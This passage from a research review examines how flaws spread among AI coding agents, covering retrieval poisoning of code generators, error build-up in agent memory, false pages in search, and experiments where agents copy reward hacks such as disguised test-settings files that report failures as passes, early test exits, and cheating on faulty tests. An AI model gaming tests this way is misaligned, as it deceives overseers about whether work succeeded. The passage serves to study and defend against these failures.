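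Recognising agents by how they write isn't reliable enough to make up for missing signatures. Horikawa and colleagues deleted the signatures from commits and trained programs to tell which ones came from agents. Given one commit of each kind, the best program picked out the agent's about 86% of the time. But because agents' commits were rare, at most a third of the commits the programs flagged had carried a signature. OpenAI's gpt-6-sol did about as well as conventional classifiers. The true accuracy is unknown, since some of the apparent false alarms may be unsigned work by agents.

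The classifiers relied mostly on the size of the change and the length of the commit message. Claude Code's messages had a median of 73 words, compared with 10 for people's. A developer who tells an agent to be brief therefore removes one of the best clues. One classifier trained only on other agents did barely better than chance on Claude Code commits.

Sometimes even the people involved disagree about how much of the code AI wrote. Horikawa and colleagues describe a pull request to an open-source media player that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, but the contributor said AI had only helped with autocompletion. The commits had no signature, so a survey would count them as human-written.

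Traces can also overstate how much an agent wrote. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) notes that an instruction file shows that a project has adopted an agent but doesn't prove that the agent wrote any particular line. People also revise what agents submit. Horikawa and colleagues cite a study in which 45.1% of merged Claude Code pull requests were changed further before or after merging. The surveys are best read as lower limits on how many projects use agents, and they give much less information about how many lines agents wrote.

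### Bug reports, forum answers and web pages

Agents looking for a fix also read bug reports. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026) analyses AI involvement in 120,918 reports from 101 open-source projects between January 2024 and September 2026. Maintainers rejected 23.5% of the AI-generated reproducers (code or steps that trigger the bug) and 5.1% of the others. Reports written with AI tended to be more complete but weren't necessarily more valid, so an agent shouldn't assume that a thorough report is correct.

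The researchers had to infer who used AI, and for what, from remarks in the discussions. This probably biases the comparison. Maintainers may be more likely to ask about AI when a report already looks wrong, which would make AI-generated reproducers seem worse than they are. AI use is also hard to identify in comments, because a person can paste in a chatbot's answer without leaving the traces that a commit has. Rejected reproducers usually stay on the page, with the rejection somewhere below them.

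The question-and-answer site Stack Overflow does not allow AI-written answers. It banned text from ChatGPT in December 2022, a few days after the chatbot's release, because too many of the answers looked plausible but were wrong. Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, later had ChatGPT answer 517 of the site's questions and found incorrect information in 52% of the answers. Current models are much better, so that figure is mainly of historical interest.

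A ban also makes AI answers harder to count, because anyone who posts one has a reason to hide it. In 2023, the company that runs the site told its volunteer moderators to stop suspending users based on AI detectors, which it considered too unreliable, and many moderators went on strike. Any estimate of how many answers are AI-written has to rely on the same kind of detector.

*An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) reports that a detector flagged 10.79% of a set of bugs from the US National Vulnerability Database as AI-generated. This figure doesn't show how much AI-written code is vulnerable. To learn whether AI code is over-represented among the bugs, we would need to know how much of all code the same detector flags, and how often it flags code that people wrote.

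Keyword searches give at best a rough idea of how often developers use AI to write documentation. In *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, Schreiber and Tippe (2025) searched GitHub in February 2024 for phrases such as "with ChatGPT" and "by GitHub Copilot". After they removed duplicates, 39% of the matching files were documentation, and they conclude that developers often use AI to write it. But a guide to a program that connects to ChatGPT could contain the same phrases even if a person wrote it.

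### How much of the code is faulty

Scans of public repositories find flaws in a minority of AI-written code, and the share depends heavily on what counts as a flaw. Schreiber and Tippe used CodeQL, GitHub's tool for finding errors in code without running it, to scan 7,117 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript files that credited an AI tool. They found that 12.1% had at least one weakness from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard catalogue of security flaws. Of the 77 types of weakness they found, SQL injection, the flaw in `find_user`, was the most severe on average. Python files had weaknesses most often, at rates of 16% to 18.5%.

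These files date from before coding agents were common, and over 90% of them credited ChatGPT. Schreiber and Tippe point out that developers who mention ChatGPT in a comment may also be less experienced than average. They also treated everything below such a comment as AI-written, but the first serious flaw was typically 43 lines further down, so a person may have written the flawed code in some files.

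Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, avoided this difficulty by comparing each file just before and just after an AI tool's commit. They checked 302,600 commits in 6,299 repositories with at least 100 stars, and counted a problem only if it was new and on a line that the commit had changed. Depending on the tool, between 7.5% and 14.8% of commits added at least one problem. Of the problems added, 89.3% were "code smells", minor flaws that make code harder to maintain but don't necessarily break it.

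The rest included real bugs. In Intel's librealsense project, Copilot replaced a number with a named constant, `DEVICE_INIT_SLEEP_SEC`, but never defined it. The program crashed when it reached that line, and a maintainer added the missing definition three weeks later. In another project, Copilot wrote code that ran a system command in a way that could let an attacker add other commands. Like `find_user`, that code worked, and a developer eventually made it safer with Copilot's help.

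Liu and colleagues found that 22.7% of the problems remained in the latest version of the project. Some of the other 77% may have disappeared because someone deleted the code around them, rather than because developers noticed and fixed them. Some of the commits were recent, so developers had had little time to fix the problems in them.

The figures above don't compare agents with people. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) does, using pull requests by five agents from AIDev, along with 4,027 by people working in some of the same repositories over the same months. Kraishan searched the added lines for patterns that suggest eight types of security weakness, and found them in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the human ones. Agents were less likely to leave passwords or access keys in the code (0.9% against 2.2%) or to use functions that run text as code (0.2% against 0.8%).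 No type of weakness was clearly more common in the agents' work.

The share of pull requests with a suspicious pattern was 1.6% for Cursor, 2.5% for Codex and 9.5% for Claude Code. Claude Code's figure is based on only 241 pull requests, about 23 of which had such a pattern. Its pull requests were also far larger than the others, with a median of 495 changed lines against 52 for people, and longer changes offer more chances for a match. Kraishan also found that developers undid 11.5% of merged human changes within 90 days, compared with 6.1% of Codex's and 14.5% of those by Devin, another coding agent.

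Pattern matching is a crude way to find vulnerabilities. One of Kraishan's early patterns flagged ordinary import statements as flaws in file-path handling, which inflated that category about 150-fold before he corrected it. Patterns can also miss flaws. His rule for SQL injection matched queries built inside the database call. The function `find_user` builds its query on the line before the call, so a rule like this might well miss it.

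The comparison also can't separate the agents' skill from the work they get. Developers may give agents small, well-defined tasks and keep the risky ones for themselves. Results can differ when people and models write code for research. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared more than 500,000 Python and Java samples by people and by three language models. The models' code was simpler and more repetitive, but it contained more high-risk vulnerabilities. Those models are now old and, unlike agents, couldn't run tests and correct their own code. Still, the study's results are a reason not to treat Kraishan's as proof that agents write safer code than people.

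Code that deals with security seems to have more problems. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) reports that command injection, SQL injection and unsafe file paths were common in a scan of 675 such pull requests. Command injection is the same mistake as in `find_user`, but in a system command instead of a database query. Raw totals can mislead because a few pull requests produce most of the warnings. For example, 15 rejected Copilot pull requests produced more than 400 of them.

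*The Quiet Contributions* (2026) examines "silent" pull requests by agents, which people accepted or rejected without discussion. It reports that 98.53% of these left the number of vulnerabilities in the project unchanged, but this figure includes any pull request that fixed one vulnerability and added another. For most of the agents, the type of weakness they introduced most often was also the one they fixed most often.

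The evidence therefore shows that flawed code is easy to find, whether agents or people wrote it, but not that an agent is worse off reading another agent's code than reading a person's. These scans also don't measure whether separate projects contain the same flaw, which is a more serious gap for studying correlated failure. A thousand projects with copies of a single bug would get the same score as a thousand projects that each had a different bug.

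### Whether search favours AI-written text

AI-written pages could reach a disproportionate number of readers if search tools ranked them higher. In *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) had language models rewrite passages by people without changing the meaning, then ran searches on a mix of both versions. Search programs based on neural networks, which compare the meaning of a query with that of each passage, tended to rank the rewritten version above the original.

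That experiment used encyclopaedia articles and scientific abstracts, and the search programs were research models from before 2024. Code may behave differently, because a rewrite that changes a function's style can leave most of its names and keywords unchanged. Commercial search engines also rank results partly by how many pages link to them and how trustworthy the site is, which should favour older pages written by people.

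The little evidence from real search results suggests the opposite. Graphite, a search-marketing firm, estimated in 2025 that AI was writing about half of all new articles on the web but only about 14% of those that ranked in Google's results. This estimate also depends on an AI detector and covers general articles rather than technical pages. The gap may also exist because new pages need time to climb the rankings. For now, there is no good reason to assume that an agent searching for code will see a higher share of AI-written solutions than the web contains.

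### When people copied from Stack Overflow

People were spreading flawed solutions long before agents could search the web. In *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues (2017) compared security-related code from Stack Overflow with the code of 1.3 million Android apps. They found matching snippets in 15.4% of the apps. Of those apps, 97.9%, or almost 200,000, contained at least one insecure snippet.

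A few bad answers can reach many projects. *An Empirical Study of C++ Vulnerabilities in Crowd-Sourced Code Examples* (Verdi, Sami and colleagues, 2020) reviewed more than 72,000 C++ snippets from Stack Overflow that also appeared in GitHub projects. It classed only a few dozen as vulnerable, about one in a thousand, but these appeared in more than 2,500 projects. Many of the vulnerable snippets were still uncorrected on Stack Overflow.

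In the theory's terms, the flawed share of the snippets was tiny, but each flawed snippet could reach many projects. The same could be true of AI-written solutions, so a low rate of flaws in a scan doesn't guarantee that few projects will end up with one. We can't infer from these studies how fast flaws spread between agents, because people copied the snippets over many years, and an agent may adapt what it finds more or less than a hurried programmer would.

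Even when a person wrote the app, a match between its code and a Stack Overflow snippet doesn't prove that the developer copied the snippet from there, because both could come from a shared source. The researchers could still assume that someone had copied something, because long pieces of code rarely match by accident. That assumption is weaker for agents, because their shared training can produce matching code without any copying.

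### What an agent actually reads

The propagation formula requires the flawed share of the solutions that agents read. Surveys can't supply it, because they count the solutions that exist online, whether or not an agent has opened them. An agent that opens a page also may not copy from it.

Even agents working at the same time may not read each other's code. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) reports that 79.4% of the 33,596 pull requests in the curated part of the AIDev dataset were open at the same time as another agent's pull request. These agents could have copied one another, but AIDev doesn't record which files or web pages each agent consulted, so we can't tell how many did.

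The closest evidence of reuse in these surveys comes from the instructions that projects write for their agents. Zarzycki found that 3.4% of the instruction sets shared a paragraph, word for word, with those of at least two other owners. A tool had probably inserted text in about half of these. Of the other 104 sets, 32 contained the same guidelines on how a coding agent should behave. Agents normally load these files when they start work, so a mistake in a shared paragraph could affect every project that uses it. The matching text doesn't show who copied whom, or whether an agent did the copying.

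## Experiments with one agent and one flawed source

Researchers can use a survey to count flawed solutions online, but they need an experiment to find out whether an agent that reads one copies it. They give a model the same task with and without the flawed material in its context. If nothing else differs, the material must have caused any consistent change in the error rate.

### Insecure examples in code generation

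Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, ran this comparison on four models from 2023 and 2024, using about 12,000 requests for functions in C, C++, Java and Python. For each request, a search program picked one example from a collection of existing functions, and the model read it before writing its own function. At first the collection held only secure functions. The researchers then added a single vulnerable function that closely matched the request.

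The share of vulnerable answers rose from 26% to 42% for GPT-4o, from 18% to 34% for Llama-3, from 25% to 44% for DeepSeek-Coder-V2 and from 29% to 48% for CodeLlama. These averages understate how readily the models copied the vulnerable function, because the search program picked it for only 38% of the requests. If GPT-4o's rate stayed at 26% on the other requests, about 68% of its answers were vulnerable when it saw that function.

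That increase of 42 percentage points puts R at roughly 0.42 for GPT-4o. When an agent reads only one example, k is 1, and R is the extra chance of a flawed solution after reading a flawed one, as long as the acceptance check treats secure and insecure code alike. The same calculation gives between 0.4 and 0.5 for the other three models. All these values are well below 1, so copying at this rate would add to the flaws that the models make unaided but wouldn't make a rare flaw widespread.

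The results depended heavily on the search program. The figures above come from one that compares the meaning of the request with that of each function. A simpler program that matches keywords picked the vulnerable function for only 5% of requests, so GPT-4o had few chances to copy the flaw, and its rate rose only from 27% to 30%.

Adding more vulnerable functions made little difference. With nine in the collection, GPT-4o's rate was 47%, only five points higher than with one, because it still read a single example. When Lin and colleagues let the models read three examples per request, the average number of vulnerable examples rose from 0.41 to 1.32, but the share of vulnerable answers across the four models rose only from 46% to 49%. Perhaps one bad example is usually enough to mislead a model that can be misled, so a second adds little.

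The effect of similarity is harder to judge because the examples that most closely matched the request were also far more likely to be vulnerable than those that had little in common with it (42% against 8%). This was because the researchers had chosen the vulnerable functions to fit the requests. Answers were vulnerable 53% of the time with the closest matches and 28% with the examples that had little in common with the request. In another set of tests, the two groups of closest matches contained similar shares of vulnerable examples, 27% and 29%, and the models' answers were vulnerable 44% and 47% of the time. Extra similarity among fairly close matches therefore seems to have had little effect in itself.

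When the models received an example with an SQL injection flaw, like the one in `find_user`, 62% of their answers were vulnerable. The figure was 79% for cross-site request forgery, which lets one website send commands to another in a logged-in user's name, and 36% for unsafe file uploads. These figures don't show how many of the flaws came from the example, because there is no baseline for each type.

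Lin and colleagues used another language model to judge whether each answer was vulnerable. They checked a sample by hand and found its judgments correct 72% to 84% of the time, depending on the programming language. Some of the answers counted in the 26% baseline may therefore not be vulnerable. If its errors were random, though, the true effect of the bad examples would be larger than measured.

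Newer and more capable agents still copy flaws from nearby code. In their C and C++ tests, Sun and colleagues took real projects with known memory bugs, removed the code that contained the bug, and asked an agent to write a replacement. In one task, the missing code needed a bounds check, which stops a program from reading or writing past the end of a block of memory. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol included the check when a neighbouring file that did a similar job had one, but left it out when the researchers removed it from that file.

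Across 20 such tasks, with five attempts at each, GPT-5.6 Sol's share of secure solutions fell from 91% to 42%. This was the largest drop among the five models, and the smallest was 25 points. The effect would probably be smaller on the average programming task, because the researchers chose tasks with similar code elsewhere in the project. Only 253 of the 804 bugs they screened had such a match.

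The effect was much weaker in their other experiment, where agents wrote 96 web applications next to finished ones. Compared with having no neighbouring applications, having insecure ones lowered the share of programs that were both correct and secure by 2.1 percentage points for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 4.5 for GLM 5.3. These agents could do the job without looking at the neighbouring applications, whereas the C and C++ agents had to understand the surrounding code to make theirs fit. A solution from the web may fall somewhere in between, since an agent doesn't need it in the way the C and C++ agents needed the surrounding code, but has gone looking for it.

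Reading insecure code didn't make the agents careless about security in general. When the neighbouring applications had only flaws that couldn't occur in the new application, the results changed little and in no consistent direction. So an agent that reads a page with an SQL injection flaw is likely to repeat that flaw if its own program queries a database, but the page probably won't make it worse at unrelated tasks such as storing passwords.

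### Agents that learn from their own past solutions

Some agents store their finished work and look up similar cases when a new task arrives, which creates a reuse loop within a single agent. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied three such agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini. One writes code to answer clinicians' questions about health records and reads four stored solutions before each of its 2,392 tasks. Another plans the path of a self-driving car and reads one stored solution before each of its 2,000 tasks. The third identifies the type of attack in network traffic and reads three stored solutions before each of its 1,200 tasks.

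All three began with a small stock of examples. The researchers then compared four rules for adding to it:

| What the agent stores | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Everything it produces | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Solutions that a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Solutions that agree with the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

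The percentages are the agents' success rates. Storing everything gave the first two agents lower rates than storing nothing, while a strict acceptance check raised the rates of all three. Approval by a language model nearly doubled the success rate on health records but still left the driving agent with a lower rate than it had with its starting stock alone. In practice, an agent usually has no known answer to compare with, so the last row shows what a nearly perfect reviewer could achieve.

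Xiong and colleagues found that the more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's answer resembled the stored answer. They call this experience-following and also saw it with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. The correlation alone doesn't prove that the agents copied, because similar tasks often have similar correct answers.

In a further test that gives better evidence, the researchers let the driving agent retrieve the same past cases but replaced its own stored paths with correct ones. It immediately did better. The gap between the two versions kept widening when the agent stored everything, or everything that passed a language model's check, as we would expect if errors were building up in the memory. With the strict check, the gap closed after roughly 2,000 tasks. In a separate run, the researchers added noise to the starting examples and let the agent store nothing new.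 Its performance fell sharply within 500 tasks.

Deleting bad examples helps only if the agent can tell which ones are bad. Xiong and colleagues removed stored solutions that had led to poor results. The deletions raised the health-record agent's success rate from 38.9% to 42.7% when results were judged against known answers. When a language model judged the results instead, the network agent's rate fell from 60.7% to 53.1%. The model's judgments sometimes led to useful examples being deleted.

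An agent that turns its experience into general advice can also write an error into that advice, and deleting the original record then wouldn't remove the error. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes this from an error that the agent only reuses. Even a corrected solution can mislead if the agent stores it without a more general lesson. The survey *From Storage to Experience* (2026) notes that a small change in circumstances may make such a solution wrong.

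Stored solutions can still be very useful. *Agent KB* (Tang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) built a shared store of about 3,000 records of earlier programming work. OpenAI's o3-mini solved 31.67% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs from GitHub, with the store and 23% without it. Part of this gain may have come from a second attempt, since the agent with the store tried each task, received advice and tried again.

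### False pages in search results

Experiments with factual questions make it easier to vary the flawed source. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) first tested single models, giving them a passage to read before they answered. A false passage about the question's subject lowered accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points, for all three models and on every task. Irrelevant passages, whether true or false, changed accuracy by at most 6 points, with one exception. A relevant true passage raised it.

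Writing style made little difference. The researchers wrote the same kind of falsehood in several rhetorical styles, and none changed the odds of an error by more than a third. A page doesn't seem to need much authority to mislead an agent either. *SafeSearch* (2025) compared an agent's yes-or-no answers with and without Google Search, and found that search mostly made the agent more accepting of risky treatments, often because it had found unreliable sources such as personal blogs.

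A misleading page's position in the search results may matter less to agents than we might expect from human readers. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) shows that one plausible false page at the top can badly mislead an agent that could also reach correct pages, but it tested only the top position. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) compared several positions, using six combinations of models and research tools. Agents adopted the false conclusion 66.2% of the time when the misleading pages came first, 65.5% when they were spread through the list and 64.5% when they came last. Position could still matter for tools that pass only the first few results to the agent.

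Timing had a larger effect. Agents that saw the misleading material just before writing up their conclusions adopted it 77% to 94% of the time. By then they had little work left that might contradict it. A coding agent that searches for a fix near the end of a long task might be in a similar position, although the experiments did not test this.

### When agents ignore what they find

Agents do not believe everything they read, however. In *LiveBrowseComp*, Fan and colleagues (2026) found that search agents often ignore even the pages that would help them. They examined four models on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult research questions with its own library of documents, each labelled to show whether it supports the answer. After a search returned a supporting document, the models used its evidence only 24.7% to 32.2% of the time.

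The researchers counted evidence as used if it appeared in the model's reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds. This would miss evidence that an agent returned to after that. But the agents also based their searches more on their own guesses than on the documents. In more than half of the queries, the key information had first appeared in the model's own reasoning, and this share rose above 60% later in the search.

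A model is sometimes harder to mislead when it relies on what it already knows. When *DeepStress* (2026) gave agents only incorrect documents, they still answered many HotpotQA questions correctly. HotpotQA asks about facts from Wikipedia, which models have often learned in training. On BrowseComp-Plus, the agents depended more on the documents.

Fan and colleagues also removed all the supporting documents from the library. Without a search tool, six models answered an average of 26.1% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. When they could search but found no support for the right answer, the average fell to 6.2%. MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5% to 8.0%. The models had often known the answer and abandoned it when they couldn't confirm it. Some of the drop may reflect caution, because declining to answer scores no better than answering wrongly.

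A model's memory can't protect it from a bad source when the answer is too new for the model to know. For their own benchmark, Fan and colleagues wrote 335 questions that depend on facts published in the previous 90 days. Every model scored below 2% without search. With search, scores ranged from 28.0% for MiniMax M2.5 to 43.2% for GPT-5.4. A programmer's questions about a newly released library are similar. Agents have the most reason to look up answers to such questions, so they may also be most exposed to bad pages when answering them.

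Relevant knowledge doesn't always protect an agent from bad code, either. In Sun and colleagues' C and C++ tests, GLM 5.3 wrote in 64% of its reasoning records that it remembered the project's original code, but it still produced less secure code when the surrounding code was insecure. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to fetch the original from the web in half of its runs, but the researchers had switched off network access, so we don't know whether the original would have helped. As the earlier results on self-review showed, agents could often identify the vulnerability afterwards when asked to look for bugs.

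A model that relies on memory can also repeat its own mistake after reading the correction. Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When LLMs Lag Behind* with 270 recent changes to Python libraries. They gave 11 models a note describing a change, such as the removal of `scipy.histogram` in favor of `numpy.histogram`, and asked for a short program that followed the note. On average, 74.6% of the programs showed some attempt to use the change, and only 42.6% of those ran. Adding the full documentation raised that share to 66.4%.

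In the programs that ignored the change, the models most often left out the function they were supposed to use, though sometimes they used the old function or invented a new one. These were mostly small or older models, including CodeLlama and GPT-4o-mini, so current agents would probably do better. The same tendency could still slow the spread of both good and bad solutions, because a model that relies on its memory instead of a page will sometimes ignore a flawed fix or the documentation that would have corrected its mistake.

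### What tests, instructions and second sources change

Running the code would have exposed many of the failures in Ashik and colleagues' experiment, because a call to a missing function produces an error. The models also improved without running their code when the researchers asked them to reason through the documentation and then check the code against it. With these steps, the share of programs that ran rose by 11.3 percentage points, and the final check contributed more than the reasoning.

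Insecure code is different because it usually works. A missing bounds check causes no trouble with a well-formed file, so an ordinary functionality test misses it, just as the test for `find_user` missed the injection flaw. Lin and colleagues' results fit this explanation. After they added the vulnerable example, far more of GPT-4o's code was vulnerable, but its similarity score against the intended function stayed at 75%.

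Sun and colleagues tested whether a web application would open files outside its own folder by trying forbidden file paths written in several ways, including encoded versions that a simple filter might miss. Their agents could build and run programs in Claude Code and Codex, but that didn't stop them from copying. The researchers didn't vary how much the agents tested, so we can't tell whether more testing would have helped.

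Instructions helped but did not solve the problem. When Sun and colleagues told agents to follow good security practice, GPT-5.6 Sol's share of secure solutions in the C and C++ tasks rose from 42% to 68% with insecure surrounding code and reached 100% with secure surrounding code. They also tried a more specific warning: "Be careful when using existing code, and don't bring in bugs from it." With either instruction, all five models still had a lower share of secure solutions when the surrounding code was insecure, by 11 to 32 percentage points.

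The warning seems to have made agents rely less on all existing code, good and bad. In the web application tests, it brought Claude Opus 5 back to the level it reached with no neighbours but didn't help GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents with the warning also gained less from secure neighbours than agents told to follow the existing style. That ordinary style request made copying worse, raising the harm that insecure neighbours did to GLM 5.3's results from 4.5 to 9 points and widening the gap in the C and C++ tasks to between 39 and 55 points across the five models. Developers who ask for a consistent style may want to add a security instruction.

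The agents rarely warned users about possible flaws on their own. Among the vulnerable C and C++ solutions, the final message mentioned the possible flaw 11.8% of the time for Claude Opus 5.5, 5.9% of the time for Claude Opus 5, and never for the other three models.

Another approach is to give the model security advice along with the code example. *Give LLMs a Security Course* (2025) describes a system that splits a programming request into smaller steps, such as allocating memory and copying text, and looks up advice for each one. *SEEK* (2026) organises known vulnerabilities and their fixes by type, so that the model can find those relevant to its task, and reports better results than earlier systems. Such advice seems promising because it can draw attention to a flaw that a functionality test would miss. But a better average score doesn't necessarily mean that the model would follow the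 advice over a vulnerable example that fits the task exactly.

For factual questions, a second source helps most when wrong sources disagree with each other. In one *DeepStress* test, each search result was equally likely to be correct or to contain errors. The correct documents all drew on the same evidence, while the researchers didn't try to keep the errors consistent. An agent could therefore compare several documents and look for the answer that kept coming up, which wouldn't work if the wrong pages were copies of one another.

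In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026), researchers gave a single model ten search results and varied how many were fabricated documents supporting the same false claim. The model became more likely to accept the claim as the number of fabricated documents rose. Simulations with repeated searches showed the same trend, and agents in them accepted the claim about 99% of the time when all ten documents were false.

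## Experiments with groups of agents that see each other's work

An agent that copies a flaw from a web page does little further harm unless other agents copy that agent's work. To find out whether they do, researchers need to observe groups of agents that can read one another's work, as three studies from 2026 did. In all three, the behaviour that spread was reward hacking, which is easier for researchers to recognise than a subtle bug.

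### One accepted cheat

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), which hasn't been peer reviewed, reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. About 80% of the agents used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade agents to alter the tests or write code for particular test inputs, so an agent could pass only by cheating. An honest agent could submit a correct program that failed, or stop and report the faulty test.

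Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16 that worked in rounds and shared a record of the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round. The system labelled code accepted if it passed the visible tests and rejected if it didn't. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

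Seeing one accepted cheat in the record was usually enough to make an agent cheat. The share of gpt-5.6-luna agents that cheated rose from 44% with no accepted cheat in the record to 96% with one and 100% with three. For gpt-4.1, the share rose from 9% to 86% and then 94%, and for gpt-5.6-terra from 17% to 58% and then 68%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 attempts in which it could see an accepted one.

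In the first round of the team experiment, when the record was still empty and agents had no example to copy, a third of them cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. When agents worked alone with that sentence in their instructions, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such sentence. Across the experiments, the cheating rate among agents with no cheat in view ranged from 0% to 44%, so comparing percentages from different experiments is risky.

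The set-up also favoured cheating more than most programming work does. The system rejected every correct program, so the accepted solutions included cheats but no sound work. Seeing honest work fail also led some agents to cheat on its own. When the record showed six honest teammates failing, 14% of agents cheated, compared with none when the record was empty.

In the first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code. The agents had copied the idea of the cheat but not the code, so an auditor searching for identical passages would probably have missed the connection.

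The test most like finding an anonymous answer on the web had a much weaker result. Vaid gave agents that were working alone an unattributed code snippet containing a working cheat, and the number that cheated rose from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60. With groups this small, the true increase could be anywhere from about 1 to 25 percentage points. Cheating was no more common when the snippet came with the name of a teammate whose submission had been accepted, so anonymity doesn't seem to explain the weak effect. The way the code was written might explain it, because in a later experiment 48 of 84 agents copied a cheat written by another agent, but only 11 of 84 copied one written by the experimenters.

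Vaid also gave agents a second problem with an empty record. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation, 70% cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen only an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so the gap shrank from 38 percentage points to 7. This is reassuring about agents that leave general notes for others, but a page with a solution usually contains the code itself.

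The largest experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted honest agents submitted correct programs. When the honest agents stayed silent, the cheating rate among the rest rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

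Those last two percentages probably exaggerate a neighbour's influence. Vaid chose only where to put the planted cheater, and a problem that tempts agents to cheat will produce more cheaters and more agents with cheating neighbours, even if neighbours have no influence on each other. The problem clearly mattered, since the growth from 11% to 30% occurred on one programming problem and all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the other.

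### Labels, audits and warnings

Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. In one experiment, 96% of agents copied a cheat labelled as accepted, and 68% still copied it when an extra line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the author had received a penalty. Vaid suggests that agents copy because they treat the accepted label as permission and because the code gives them a working method that honest teammates lack. A rejection removes that permission, but agents can still see the method.

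An AI reviewer had the same problem. It approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw these cheats in the record also cheated. Some of them might have cheated anyway, given how much cheating varied among agents that saw no example. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would work better.

Adding a note to the record that the cheat had passed because the test was faulty cut copying by about half for gpt-4.1 (86% to 44%) and gpt-5.6-terra (61% to 32%), but only from 95% to 81% for gpt-5.6-luna. A notice that the record only described what teammates had done had little effect, reducing copying by gpt-4.1 from 86% to 80%.

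News of a punishment can have a larger effect in other kinds of work. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models choose a supplier for a company under an environmental rule that made the lawful choice almost twice as expensive. When the fine for a violation was small and unlikely, Grok 4.1 Fast obeyed the rule 8% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 12%. After the models learned that another company had paid a fine, these figures rose to 92% and 80%. News that a peer had escaped an audit significantly lowered compliance in only two of the twelve models. Choosing a supplier is very different from programming, but here too agents changed their behaviour because of what had happened to someone else.

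Warnings from honest agents could greatly reduce cheating if the cheat had not yet been accepted. In teams whose record had no labels, a chat message that named the faulty test and the rule reduced the number of cheating agents from 54 of 84 to 18. In another experiment with one cheater among six teammates, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But when the record labelled the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite the warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

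A warning's position may also matter. An honest agent's note inside the record, above its own code, made almost no difference, with 78 of 84 agents cheating when it was there and 81 when it wasn't. But that record also labelled the cheat as accepted, so the label may explain the result rather than the position. In the large networks, where nothing had a label, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12% with warnings and 30% without.

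Vaid recommends that systems accept work only after it passes hidden tests and give honest agents a way to get an acceptance reversed. Hidden tests would have caught these cheats, which were written for tests the agents could see.

### Passing a trick down a line of agents

Hu and colleagues, whose theorem gives the propagation factor, started their chains with two small open models, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and Gemma-3-12B. They trained both on invented documents about test programs, then rewarded them for passing tests that were easy to cheat. Each model came to use one trick most often. Qwen added a file that looked like ordinary test settings but reported failures as passes, and Gemma ended the tests early.

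The researchers then showed code from these two sources to 14 other models, presenting it as teammates' solutions that had passed the automatic tests. All the examples solved problems other than the one the model was given, and the instructions neither mentioned nor forbade such tricks. The table shows the share of each model's submissions that contained a confirmed hack after the model had read five examples. The last column shows the results for examples from a later agent in one of the chains.

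| Model that read the examples | Disguised settings file | Early exit, from Gemma | Early exit, after six steps of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 73.6% | 15.2% | 41.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.0% | 28.0% | 68.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72.0% | 14.3% | 50.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 25.2% | 12.1% | 66.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.7% | 9.3% | 17.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 12.7% | 0.6% | 12.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 2.8% |
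| GPT-5.5 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.0% | 0.9% | 11.2% |

The other five models stayed below 4% in every column. Hu and colleagues think the settings file spread more easily because it resembled reusable tools for running tests, whereas a bare command to stop has no obvious connection to solving a problem.

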